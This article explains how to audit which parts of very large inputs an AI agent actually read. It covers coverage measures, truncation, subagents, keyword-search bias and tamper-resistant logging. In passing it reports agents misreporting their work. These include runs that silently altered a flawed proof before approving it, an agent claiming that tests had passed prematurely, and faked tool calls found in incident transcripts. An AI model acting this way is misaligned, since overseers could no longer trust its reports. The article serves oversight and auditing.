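# Auditing what a long-context agent chose not to read

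## How agents work through inputs they do not read in full

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search command or a file reader, and uses their results to choose its next step. People give agents very large inputs, such as a code repository, a legal case file, or several thousand incident reports, and ask for a conclusion about the whole. The agent usually reads a small part and answers from that. Auditing such an agent means finding out which part it left unread, whether that part differs from what it read, and how reliable its conclusion is as a result.

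### Contexts, harnesses and transcripts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is the text a model has before it at a given step, including its instructions, the user's request, and the results of earlier tool calls. Only text in the context can directly inform the answer. Every model has a context window, a hard limit on the length of its context.

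The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, runs its tool calls and records them. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool call. In their example, a user asks Codex to fix a type error in main.py. Codex prints the file, patches it and runs the tests. The test output is so long that the context becomes too large for Codex to continue.

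At that point the harness uses compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the history so far and the summary replaces the history in all later steps. The harness often keeps the full transcript of messages, tool calls and results, but the agent no longer works from it. Compaction can lose a lot of information. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item was on the list. The answers afterwards were close to random guesses. An agent may therefore read a passage early in a run and retain none of it when it writes its conclusion.

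Agents can also delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second model instance with its own context. The subagent returns a report, and the first agent usually sees none of the text it is based on.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a user points an agent to a folder of 3,000 hospital incident reports, two million tokens in all, and asks which hospitals had an infusion pump fail. A typical run would go like this (the figures are invented):

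1. The agent checks the size of the folder with a command that counts files and characters, and finds that the text will not fit in its context.
2. It prints the first lines of two or three reports to see how they are laid out.
3. It searches with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The command `grep -n -i -E "pump.{0,40}(fail|stop)" *.txt` finds every line where "pump" comes before "fail" or "stop" with at most 40 characters in between. It returns 140 lines, each from a different report.
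4. It opens a window of some 200 tokens around each hit.
5. A looser search for "infusion" turns up 400 further reports. The agent splits these into four chunks and gives each chunk to a subagent, which reads it and reports back in a paragraph.
6. It stops calling tools and answers with a list of eleven hospitals.

The searches scanned all 3,000 reports with a program, but the tools surfaced, or showed to the agent or a subagent, far less of the text. The windows contained 28,000 tokens and the reports shown to subagents about 267,000, so the run's coverage, the share of the input that the tools surfaced, was about 15% in tokens (other units would give other figures). No model saw the remaining 2,460 or so reports, apart from the few opened at the start. Both searches would have missed a report describing an "infusor" that "cut out".

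Real harnesses push agents towards reading files only in part. *Taxi* (2026), a system for analysing what agents do, treats it as established that coding agents constantly explore code with exact-text and regular-expression search. The Codex instructions reprinted in *PEEK* (2026) tell the agent to search with a fast pattern-matching program and to avoid scripts that output "larger chunks of a file". The harness described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) caps file listings at 500 entries and shows the beginning and end of a long file. By contrast, the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) records whether the agent has read a file in full and rejects edits to any file it has not. This rule protects the files the agent changes, but not those it only draws conclusions about.

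Some developers train models to read selectively. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate the size of an input, build a searchable index if the input is too big, read selected chunks, write notes and then delete the raw text from the context. The run ends when the model judges its notes sufficient.

### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system built around this way of working. The harness stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session, instead of putting it straight into the model's context as an ordinary call would. It gives the model little more than the variable's length, its opening and a way to access the rest. The model writes code that searches or slices the variable, and the harness returns a shortened version of whatever the code prints. The code can also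 call a second model on any slice, including inside a loop, so a few lines can launch thousands of subagents. The first version of the paper attributes the low cost on huge inputs to the model's ability to "filter input context without explicitly seeing it".

One published run shows how much of its input an agent can filter out. GPT-5 received 1,000 documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens, and a riddle about a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a fish stew. It first searched for nine terms. Some came from the question ("festival", "beauty pageant"), while others, such as "La Union" and "dinengdeng", were guesses from the model's own knowledge of the Philippines. The code returned at most five hits per term, with 400 characters on either side of each. One snippet, from the seventh document, looked promising. A subagent read it and returned a name, which two more calls confirmed.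 The answer was correct, and the run cost about eight cents.

Nine search terms with five hits each give at most 45 snippets, or about 36,000 characters (roughly 9,000 tokens). The seventh document adds another 8,300 tokens if it was of average length, so the models together saw about 0.2% of the input. The code may not have scanned every document either, because it stopped searching for a term after five hits, and for a word as common as "festival" those could all have come from the first few dozen documents. The system prompt instructed the model to "explicitly look through the entire context" before answering. This instruction had no visible effect, but the answer was still right, which illustrates why the final answer is a poor guide to what an agent read.

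### Three kinds of task

Whether 0.2% is enough depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues sort tasks by how the amount of relevant text grows with the length of the input.

The simplest kind of task requires finding one fact, or a small fixed number of facts, however long the input is. Examples include needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a sentence in unrelated text, and the pageant riddle from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark.

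In a second kind of task, the answer depends on nearly every line. In OOLONG, a benchmark of this type, the agent gets a list of thousands of trivia questions and must determine, for example, whether more of them call for a number or a description. The text does not include labels for the type of answer, so a program cannot count them. Some model has to read each line, so the work grows in proportion to the input.

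The most demanding kind of task involves pairs. In OOLONG-Pairs, the agent must find every pair of users who together satisfy some condition. The work grows with the square of the number of entries, because *n* entries form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 pairs for a thousand entries.

The scores below are for GPT-5, a 2025 model. The absolute scores are of historical interest, but the pattern across the rows matters more. "Code only" means that the model could search and slice the input but could not call subagents.

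| Benchmark | Input (tokens) | What the answer depends on | Prompt in context | Code only | Code and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | a few documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | nearly every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | nearly every pair | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The zero in the top row reflects an input too big for the model's window. Searching alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement there. On OOLONG, searching alone did worse than plain reading, and Zhang and colleagues report that without subagents the model had to fall back on keyword heuristics for tasks like this. Deeper delegation, where subagents launch their own subagents, raised GPT-5 to 76.0 on the pairs task but did not reliably help a weaker model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi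 K2, found that deeper delegation badly hurt performance.

Two of the printed runs show that an agent can answer correctly after reading only part of its input, and that full coverage does not guarantee that its answer rests on what it read. In one, the open model Qwen3-Coder had to compare two label counts over 3,182 questions and was told not to "guess, estimate, or approximate the result". The printed code classifies only the first thousand or so, about a third, and the model answered correctly from those. In the other, the same model passed all the lines of a pairs task to subagents and assembled an answer from their labels in code. It then repeated the work several times and returned a different answer, which was wrong.

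### Why designers want selective reading

Cost is the most obvious reason agents do not read their inputs in full. At the prices that Tirmazi and colleagues quote for Claude Fable 5, a single call that reads 800,000 tokens costs $8 for the input alone, and an agent may make dozens of calls in a run, though caching lowers the price of repeated text. Long contexts also slow the hardware. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured three large open models on rented processors and found that each generated token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token context window as with a 16,000-token one.

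The other reason is accuracy. Models tend to do worse as their contexts grow, an effect called context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. At the longer length, most of the models also made up answers more often about things absent from the documents.

Length itself may not be what lowers accuracy on long inputs. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), neutral filler left accuracy at 0.97 or higher on four of five models, in tests that ran to 4,000 tokens for all four and to 32,000 for one. A single statement that gave a rival answer to the question multiplied the loss by between 9 and 110. These are short contexts by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the largest inputs. It suggests curating what enters the context, but for an auditor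 that remedy also carries a risk. A passage that contradicts the evidence may be noise, or it may be the counter-evidence that the user most needed the agent to find, and a search that is good at excluding noise will tend to exclude counter-evidence too.

### Short contexts on seven long-input benchmarks

Belcak and colleagues argue most strongly for selective reading. They ran seven long-input benchmarks in two ways. In the baseline, the full input was placed in the model's context. In the alternative, the harness stored the input as text files, which the agent searched and read with ordinary commands, and the context was compacted whenever it approached a set limit. The table gives percentage scores for full input and then for selective reading at the tightest limit they tried, which was 48,000 tokens on Needle in a Haystack and 16,000 on the other benchmarks.

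| Benchmark | What it asks for | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | multiple-choice questions on varied long texts | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 |
| LOONG | answers spread over several reports, cases or papers | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning across sets of real documents | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | one planted sentence | 60.0 → 100 | 80.0 → 100 |
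| RULER | retrieval, tracking and word counts (recall) | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 32 scattered numbers (exact match) | 65.1 → 81.2 | 76.6 → 81.2 |
| BABILong | linked facts buried in books | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 |

Selective reading beat the baseline or came within half a point of it in every row. Some of its lead is less impressive than it looks, because the RULER texts ran to 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000, so the baseline could never have held a whole text at once. The LongBench v2 baseline, unlike the other six, drew heavily on cached input, as a run of many steps does and a single reading does not. This suggests that both sides read selectively, which would explain why they tie. The results on LOONG and AA-LCR matter most because those benchmarks use real documents and spread the evidence over several of them.

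Belcak and colleagues estimate cost savings of 4.4 to 233 times across the two models, assuming that providers would pass on the lower cost of serving short contexts. The savings are smaller at list prices. The cost of the 1,600 LOONG questions with Opus 4.5 fell from $1,367.50 to $502.10, and the cost of LongBench v2 with GPT 5.6 Sol rose slightly.

The most important result for an auditor is that, apart from some outliers, the total length of the agent's conversations stayed in roughly the same range while the documents grew by orders of magnitude. Belcak and colleagues found this by plotting the length of each Opus 4.5 conversation against the length of the document for LongBench v2 and LOONG. They take it as a sign that the tasks need little information. But the agent was also told to "read only what you need" and "Do NOT try to dump the whole document", and its reading tool returned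 at most 8,000 characters at a time.

### What flat reading leaves unread

If an agent reads *r* tokens of an input of *N* tokens, its coverage is at most *r*/*N*. An agent that reads 20,000 tokens covers at most 20% of a 100,000-token input, leaving at least 80,000 tokens unread, and at most 1% of a two-million-token input, leaving at least 1,980,000 unread. Coverage is lower if 20,000 tokens is the length of the whole conversation, which also contains instructions, commands, the model's own writing and passages that the agent opened twice.

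Belcak and colleagues publish token totals that allow a rough estimate of how much of the input an agent read. On AA-LCR, GPT 5.6 Sol took in about 11,000 new tokens per question, compared with 94,000 when it received the full input. It scored 83% after seeing at most an eighth of the text. On BABILong, the ratio of new tokens to full-input tokens is about 3%.

Reading only part of the input is a success as engineering, and nothing in these results suggests that designers will give it up. Belcak and colleagues could call it a success because every benchmark comes with an answer key. Someone overseeing an agent on real work has no answer key, and the agent's report reads much the same whether the agent read 1% of the input or all of it.

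For many practical questions, how much an agent must read depends on the answer. Take the question "Does any of these contracts let the lender call in the loan early?" If the answer is yes, a single clause settles it. If the answer is no, the agent can establish that only by reading every contract or by running a search known to catch every wording of such a clause. An agent that reads 20,000 tokens, finds nothing and reports that there is no such clause has made a claim about every contract after a reading that could only have established a yes. The overseer may be able to work out from the transcript which text the tools surfaced and, by subtraction, which text they did not.

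## What counts as read, and how coverage is measured

To do that subtraction, an auditor has to decide what counts as reading. "The agent read the file" may mean that a search program scanned the file, that one of its lines appeared in the search results, or that the model processed the whole file and used its contents.

### A ladder from available to used

An agent can have five ordered degrees of contact with a passage. The right-hand column applies them to the invented run on 3,000 hospital incident reports.

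| Rung | Meaning | Hospital run |
|---|---|---|
| Available | the passage is in the input and the agent could open it | 3,000 reports |
| Scanned | a program, such as a pattern search, passed over it | 3,000 reports |
| Surfaced | a tool result put it in a model's context | text from about 540 reports |
| Attended to | the model took it into account while working | unknown |
| Used | the answer depends on it | probably some report for each hospital named |

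With the transcript and a copy of the input, an auditor can work out which passages were available, which ones a program scanned and which ones the tools returned to the model, but not which ones the model attended to. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked it to approve the proof. The runs that approved it restated the flawed step in corrected form without mentioning the change. The transcript of such a run looks the same as that of a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

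An agent's output gives only partial evidence of which passages it used. If the answer quotes a line, or the agent edits it, the agent probably relied on it. But a model may know a fact from training, as GPT-5 did when it guessed "La Union" before seeing any document in the pageant example. A passage can also shape an answer without appearing in it, for instance by leading the model to drop a line of inquiry. A direct test is to remove the passage, run the agent again several times and see whether the answer changes. Testing every passage in a large input this way would take too many runs, so coverage is defined by what the tools returned.

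### One run, several percentages

Coverage depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a repository has 100 files, 10,000 lines and 120,000 tokens. An agent prints the first ten lines of 86 files, at six tokens per line, and reads four other files in full, each 85 lines long with an average of twelve tokens per line. No tool result contains anything from the remaining ten files.

| Unit | Surfaced | Total | Coverage |
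|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Files surfaced in full | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Lines | 860 + 340 = 1,200 | 10,000 | 12% |
| Tokens | 5,160 + 4,080 = 9,240 | 120,000 | 7.7% |

The agent could truthfully report that it had looked at 90% of the files, although 88% of the lines never reached a model.

Smyth and colleagues, who use touched files to check agents' reports of their own work, found that 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had surfaced fewer than half of the lines. Some tools use an even looser standard than touched files. *ambits*, which tracks what Claude Code reads in a codebase, grades each function and class as unseen, name only, overview, signature or full body. Its headline figure counts anything above unseen, including a name in a file listing. In its sample report, one file with eight functions and classes scores 100% as seen and 12% as read in full.

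Line coverage can also mislead. Suppose an input has 99 reports of 100 lines each and one machine log of 90,100 lines. An agent that reads every report and skips the log scores 99% by file and 9.9% by line. Whether the omission matters depends on what the log contains. An auditor should report both figures and name the largest unread files.

### Computing coverage from a transcript

There are two ways to find out which lines a tool call surfaced. One is to parse the command. For example, `sed -n '10,20p' billing.py` prints lines 10 to 20 of billing.py. The other is to search the input for the text the call returned.

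Parsing the agent's commands is quick and identifies the file, but it fails on commands the parser does not support. *agentcov*, an open-source tool, recognises common reading commands and records search hits separately from direct reads. It logs other commands that look like reads as unknown, instead of treating them as reads of the whole file. An agent that slices its input with its own Python code, as the models in *Recursive Language Models* do, would produce many unknowns. Matching the returned text works however the agent obtained it, but it cannot identify the source of a line that appears in several files.

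The procedure below combines the two methods. The rules for matching text are those of Smyth and colleagues.

1. Before the run, freeze a copy of the input and list every file in it, using a program that the agent does not control. Write down any exclusions. The copy has to be frozen because agents often edit files as they work, which shifts line numbers.
2. Convert every line to lower case, remove punctuation and symbols, and collapse repeated spaces. Keep the lines that are not empty and that occur in only one file. These are the measurable lines.
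3. Collect all tool calls and results, including those of subagents. Harnesses may store subagents' sessions separately, so a transcript of the main agent alone can miss most of the reading.
4. Map each result to line ranges, using the command and any line numbers in the output, and check the ranges against the returned text. Where the command is no help, search the result for measurable lines.
5. Merge the lines surfaced to all the agents, counting each line once.
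6. Divide by the totals from the frozen inventory.

In symbols, let *U*(*f*) be the set of measurable lines in file *f*, and let *S* be the set of lines that appeared in tool results. Then:

- file coverage = (number of files with at least one line in both *U*(*f*) and *S*) / (number of files with at least one measurable line)
- line coverage = Σ |*U*(*f*) ∩ *S*| / Σ |*U*(*f*)|, summing over all files

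For token coverage, weight each line by its length in tokens.

Counting only measurable lines can change the result a great deal. Suppose that every file in the invented repository opens with the same ten-line licence notice. The agent that printed the first ten lines of 86 files then saw only the notice and learned nothing about those files, so under the rule they do not count as touched. The four files it printed in full contribute 75 measurable lines each, or 300 out of 9,000. Coverage falls from 90% to 4% by file and from 12% to 3.3% by line.

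### Hard cases

A search that finds no hits in a file does not raise coverage, because the program scanned the file but showed the agent none of its text. If the search worked, the auditor learns only that no line matched the pattern. Rajiv, in *“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, describes an agent that searched a chat workspace for an event. One of its queries put a display name in a field that required an ID. The service accepted the faulty filter and returned nothing, and the agent wrongly told its user that the event had never happened. Rajiv recommends a positive control, a search through the same filters for an item known to be there. An audit can report a zero result backed by such a control separately from coverage, as a finding about one pattern in one set of files.

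An audit tool that relies on commands alone can overstate coverage when output is truncated. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (November 2025) passed on a finding that Codex cut tool output longer than 256 lines or 10 kilobytes and showed the model only the first and last 128 lines. An agent that printed a 1,000-line file would have seen at most about a quarter of it, but a parser that relied on the command would have recorded the whole file as read. Similar limits still exist. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex caps each stored tool output at 12,000 tokens. Agents may not ask for the rest. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Vaughan (2026) cites an analysis by Petrova and colleagues of production logs from software that connects agents to seven online services, in which no agent ever requested the second part of a truncated result. The auditor should therefore count only the text that the model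 received.

Coverage can be measured for each agent separately or merged across the main agent and its subagents. If a subagent reads a 2,000-line file and reports one sentence, the merged measure counts all 2,000 lines as read, though the agent that writes the conclusion has seen only the one-sentence report. The merged figure is right for finding text that no model saw, but it overstates what any one model could compare or connect. In the sample display of *ambits*, a session with several agents has 95% coverage overall, though no single agent has more than 41%. An audit should give the main agent's figure next to the merged one, particularly when the conclusion depends on comparing distant parts of the input.

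Coverage for the whole run includes text that compaction later removed from the context, because a model had the chance to act on it. But the agent may answer without rereading that text. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, studied an agent that reproduced the calculations in 111 physics papers. Compaction occurred in 16% of sessions, and the agent afterwards relied on its saved files and work log instead of rereading the paper. If the transcript marks each compaction, an auditor can also compute coverage for only the text still in context at the end.

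Exact duplicates have no measurable lines, so the rule drops both copies from the numerator and the denominator. An input of mostly duplicated files could then get a high score based on the few files that remain. The auditor can avoid this by merging identical files into one item before counting and noting where the copies are. The rule handles near-duplicates better. If two drafts of a contract differ in one clause, only the lines of that clause are measurable, and an agent that skipped the clause in one draft gets no credit for reading the rest of that draft. This is the right result for a question about what changed between the drafts.

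Hidden and ignored files can be missing from the coverage calculation altogether. According to ripgrep's *User Guide*, this widely used search program by default skips hidden files, binary files and anything on the project's ignore list, and does not follow symbolic links. Suppose a folder holds 1,000 files, the program skips 200 of them, and the agent touches 400 of the others. Its coverage is 40%, but if the auditor builds the inventory with the same program and defaults, the 200 files are missing there too and coverage appears to be 50%. The skipped files may be important, since the guide's own example of an ignored folder is one named "log", and logs are often the main evidence when something has gone wrong. *agentcov* reports zero coverage for text files the agent never read, but it takes its list from the files that the version-control program Git tracks, so it leaves out untracked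 files.

### Coverage in an audit of OpenSSH

These measurements are useful to security reviewers because an agent cannot find a bug in code it never opened. Asymmetric Research's *Understanding Agents* describes a tool, released in 2026, that converts the session files of Codex and Claude Code into line ranges. It links each range to the subtask the agent was reading it for, and displays the codebase with the covered lines in green. A human reviewer can then compare the covered files with where they think an attacker would get in, and send the agent to places it missed.

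Asymmetric Research tried the tool on OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines. The agents had to look for a flaw that would let an attacker run code before logging in. Asymmetric Research did five runs for each setting, all with the same prompt. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons.

| Model and effort | Median lines per run | Files per run | Distinct files over five runs |
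|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 8,300 | about 24 | between 40 and 62 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 13,500 | about 35 | between 40 and 62 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 17,700 | about 40 | between 40 and 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 30,300 | not given | 395 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 31,800 | not given | 298 |

The line counts include each line once per run, however often the agent returned to it. They include lines that also occur in other files, so they are not comparable with the measurable lines above. They also don't show what share of the codebase the agent read.

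GPT-5.4 kept to the code that handles connections before login, and at higher effort it mainly read more of that area. Opus 4.6 ranged much more widely. The newer models of late 2026 may behave differently, but two of the patterns still matter for auditors. First, coverage varied between runs with identical instructions. One Opus run at medium effort reached about 50,000 lines, against a median of 30,300, so an auditor has to measure the run being audited rather than rely on a typical figure for the model. Second, repeating a run did not reliably fill the gaps. At each effort level, GPT-5.4's five runs together touched at most 62 distinct files, so the later runs mostly went back to the same part of the codebase.

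### Comparing what agents read with what they needed

Coverage gives every line equal weight. If someone has marked the lines that a task requires, an auditor can measure how many of those the agent found, which is more useful. *ContextBench* (2026) marks these lines for 1,136 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a code repository. Expert developers started from a known correct fix and traced the code it depends on, aiming for a set of passages that was sufficient but compact. As a check, GPT-5 received only those passages and had five attempts to write a fix that passed the tests. If it failed, additional annotators revised the markings. The marked code averages four files and about 460 lines per task.

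If *G* is the marked code and *A* is the agent's code, recall is |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, the share of the needed code that the agent found. Precision is |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A*|, the share of the agent's code that was needed. The table gives both as percentages for four models from 2025, all run with the same simple harness on a subset of 500 tasks. A block is a definition such as a function or a class.

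| Model | File recall / precision | Block recall / precision | Line recall / precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2 / 70.9 | 64.5 / 36.9 | 60.6 / 30.1 | 47.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 66.5 | 63.1 / 44.9 | 58.8 / 37.4 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 / 75.2 | 39.3 / 63.2 | 31.3 / 52.9 | 36.4 |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0 / 69.3 | 47.8 / 57.6 | 40.4 / 48.5 | 40.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better on files than on lines, finding 59% of the needed files but only 31% of the needed lines. With GPT-5, the OpenHands harness had the highest file recall of five harnesses, at 73.3%, but its line recall was 47.2%, lower than the 60.6% reached with the simple harness, which gives the model ordinary shell commands.

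One failed OpenHands run shows how an agent can know that a file exists and still leave it unread. The task was to fix time zone handling in Django, a web framework that works with several databases. The agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code. Its directory listing also showed the SQLite and Oracle folders, but the agent did not explore them. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but fixed it only for MySQL.

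These scores measure use indirectly, because *A* in the formulas is each agent's own list of the files and line ranges it had used, which it had to provide before submitting a fix. *ContextBench* also logs the code that each agent inspected, and calculates what share of the needed code in that log is missing from the list. The share was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2. *ContextBench* interprets this as evidence that agents find code and then fail to use it. That is plausible, especially as the two models with the largest shares solved the fewest tasks. But an agent may also use a passage and forget to list it, so the figures are weak evidence about the top rung of the ladder.

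A cruder test, which needs no list from the agent, is to check whether its logs contain any of the needed files. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) examined logs from 287 tasks in which an agent had to find relevant files given, for example, an error message or a reviewer's comment. Depending on the agent, the logs contained none of the needed files in 27% to 35% of the tasks. In these cases, the agents stopped even though they could have continued searching.

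On real work the auditor rarely has markings like these. In ContextBench, an expert needed about 40 minutes per task to produce them, even with a correct fix to start from. For an open question such as "Is there anything wrong in these files?", no one can mark the relevant lines without doing the review.

### Why higher coverage is not the same as a better review

Coverage may be a poor measure of performance. Asymmetric Research warns against treating its line counts as performance scores, since close reasoning about a small, intricate piece of code may be worth more than a skim of the whole project. ContextBench's results are consistent with this. GPT-5 had slightly higher line recall than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but solved fewer tasks, and nearly 70% of the lines it listed were not needed.

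Full coverage can also coincide with very little scrutiny. In Huang's study, the agent first loaded each physics paper into its context in full. It then raised 88 substantive concerns about the papers' methods, 85 of them only after it had run a calculation. Reading alone turned up a genuine problem in two of the 111 papers. The prompt asked the agent to reproduce the results and not to criticise them, so an agent told to review the papers might catch more by reading. Still, an audit that measured only coverage would have missed most of what mattered about these sessions.

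The objection applies to high coverage but not to low coverage. When Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if all the lines needed to recognise it had surfaced, and 1.8% of the time if they had not. Because an agent is very unlikely to report a problem in text it has not seen, coverage is most useful for showing where a conclusion has no support. It is a poor target for training. If developers rewarded agents for high coverage, the easiest response would be to print every file, which would fill the context with text the agent had no use for and could make its answers worse.

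### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

All these calculations assume that the transcript is accurate, so the harness has to write it without relying on the agent's account. ContextBench shows how easily a transcript can get mixed up with that account. In OpenHands, the agent had to announce each file and line range in a marker before printing it. In another harness, Devstral 2 wrote a marker for lines 1 to 100 of a Django file in the same reply as 107 commands and a premature claim that the tests had passed. The harness rejected the reply because it contained more than one command. A log built from such markers would count lines as read even though no tool had returned them.

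Where the record is stored also matters, because an agent with permission to write there could damage it deliberately or by accident, for example while clearing disk space. Asymmetric Research notes that Codex and Claude Code keep their session files in the user's home folder, on the machine where the agent runs its commands. Smyth and colleagues cite the research organisation METR's investigation of a 2026 hacking incident, in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

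The general remedy is to send each event to a separate system as it happens, under an account that the agent cannot use. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains how to export Codex's events to an outside collector. With the exporter set to "none", Codex records events but sends nothing, so an overseer has to check the setting before the run.

A hash chain gives further protection. Each log entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. *Agentmetry*, a monitoring tool for coding agents, writes its log this way. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all the fingerprints, so the overseer needs to keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere. A hash chain also cannot correct an entry that was false when the tool wrote it.

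The record also has to contain enough to repeat the calculation: every tool result as the model received it, the subagents' sessions, the point of each compaction, and a fingerprint of the frozen input. Keeping all of this can conflict with privacy. *agentcov* omits raw tool output from its event log, which keeps source code out of the log, but an auditor working only from that log cannot check whether a result was cut short. For a legal case file or patient reports, the full transcript contains everything the agent saw, so it needs the same protection as the originals.

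## Selection bias, and what a partial reading can show

An overseer can work out from a good transcript which 12% of an input an agent saw. Whether a conclusion drawn from that 12% also holds for the rest depends on how the agent chose it. If the agent had picked passages at random, the part it read would probably resemble the whole. But agents mostly pick passages by searching, which turns up some kinds of text more often than others.

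### Targeting and bias

The chance that an agent reads a given passage depends on the agent's search terms, the names and order of the files, the limits of the tools and the model's guesses. Selection bias is the error that arises when this chance is related to what the passage contains. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) describes the unbiased case as one where the chance of recording a value does not depend on the value.

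A useful search breaks this rule on purpose. The agent with the 3,000 hospital incident reports searched for "pump" close to "fail" or "stop" because it wanted to read the relevant reports and skip the others. That is efficient if the user wants a list of hospitals where a pump failed. But if the user then asks what share of pump incidents were mechanical failures rather than, say, wrong doses, the share among the search's 140 hits will be close to 100% whatever the true figure is, because the search could return only lines that mention failing or stopping. The looser search for "infusion" selected reports by topic rather than outcome, so it would give a fairer estimate, as long as hospital staff use that word equally often for both kinds of incident.

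### Words the search did not anticipate

The best-known measurement of what keyword searches miss comes from a lawsuit. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, IBM's search software, on just under 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large company. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Each search went through several revisions and ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

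Blair and Maron then estimated how much the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved documents where they expected to find relevant ones, and the lawyers judged the samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests scored, recall averaged 20%. This is an upper estimate, because Blair and Maron did not sample the rest of the unretrieved documents. The lawyers had no reason to suspect a problem, because about 79% of the documents they received were relevant and they never saw the ones the searches had missed.

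For one request about an accident, the queries combined the word "accident" with relevant names. People who were critical of the event called it an accident, but those involved, who were perhaps to blame, tended to write "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The chance of finding a document therefore depended on its writer's view of the accident, which is selection bias in the strict sense. The queries probably missed some of the documents that mattered most to the case.

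Other requests failed because people had several names for the same thing. Blair and Maron found that people writing about "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They searched for more names for over 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the searchers had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents.

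Requiring several words makes the losses worse. In Blair and Maron's model, a two-word query finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of both words and the document contains both. If these four events are independent and have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the chance of success is their product, about 13%. For a five-word query with all ten probabilities at 0.7, the chance is under 3%. The hospital agent's first pattern has the same weakness because it requires "pump" and a word for failure, in that order and close together.

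An agent today should do better than the paralegals. It can try fifty synonyms in seconds and could follow the "trap correction" trail in minutes. It may also have semantic search, which looks for text similar in meaning to a plain-language description. But *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) notes that plain word matching remains effective when the model is capable and has suitable access to the results. The 20% figure therefore does not carry over to agents. Still, nobody outside the case could have guessed "Roman circle method", and an agent would have to keep searching after its results already seemed good, which the lawyers did not do.

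Some developers tell their agents not to use pattern matching. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained agents on questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. For this task, their prompt for agents that can launch subagents forbids regular expressions and string matching, on the grounds that an accurate answer requires reading the text. They also instructed the model that graded the subagents during training to fail any answer that came from pattern matching, because such a heuristic "may not be reliable in general".

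The agents without subagents learned to rely almost entirely on pattern matching. They had little choice, since the transcripts were too long for the context window they had in training. They scored 0.203 on average, against 0.320 for the agents that split the transcript into chunks and read it. On the questions where both kinds of agent scored above zero, the reading agents took 14 times as long. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pattern matching, because the two kinds of agent also differed in their prompts and training.

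### Names, links and first impressions

Code search depends heavily on names. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, point out that the usual benchmarks are built from bug reports, which often name the function or file at fault. They wrote 25 queries without such hints, such as one for all functions with more than 15 parameters, except those named `__init__`. The existing methods they tested did far worse on these queries than on the usual benchmarks. An agent that relies on names will tend to miss a problem in a file whose name does not suggest it.

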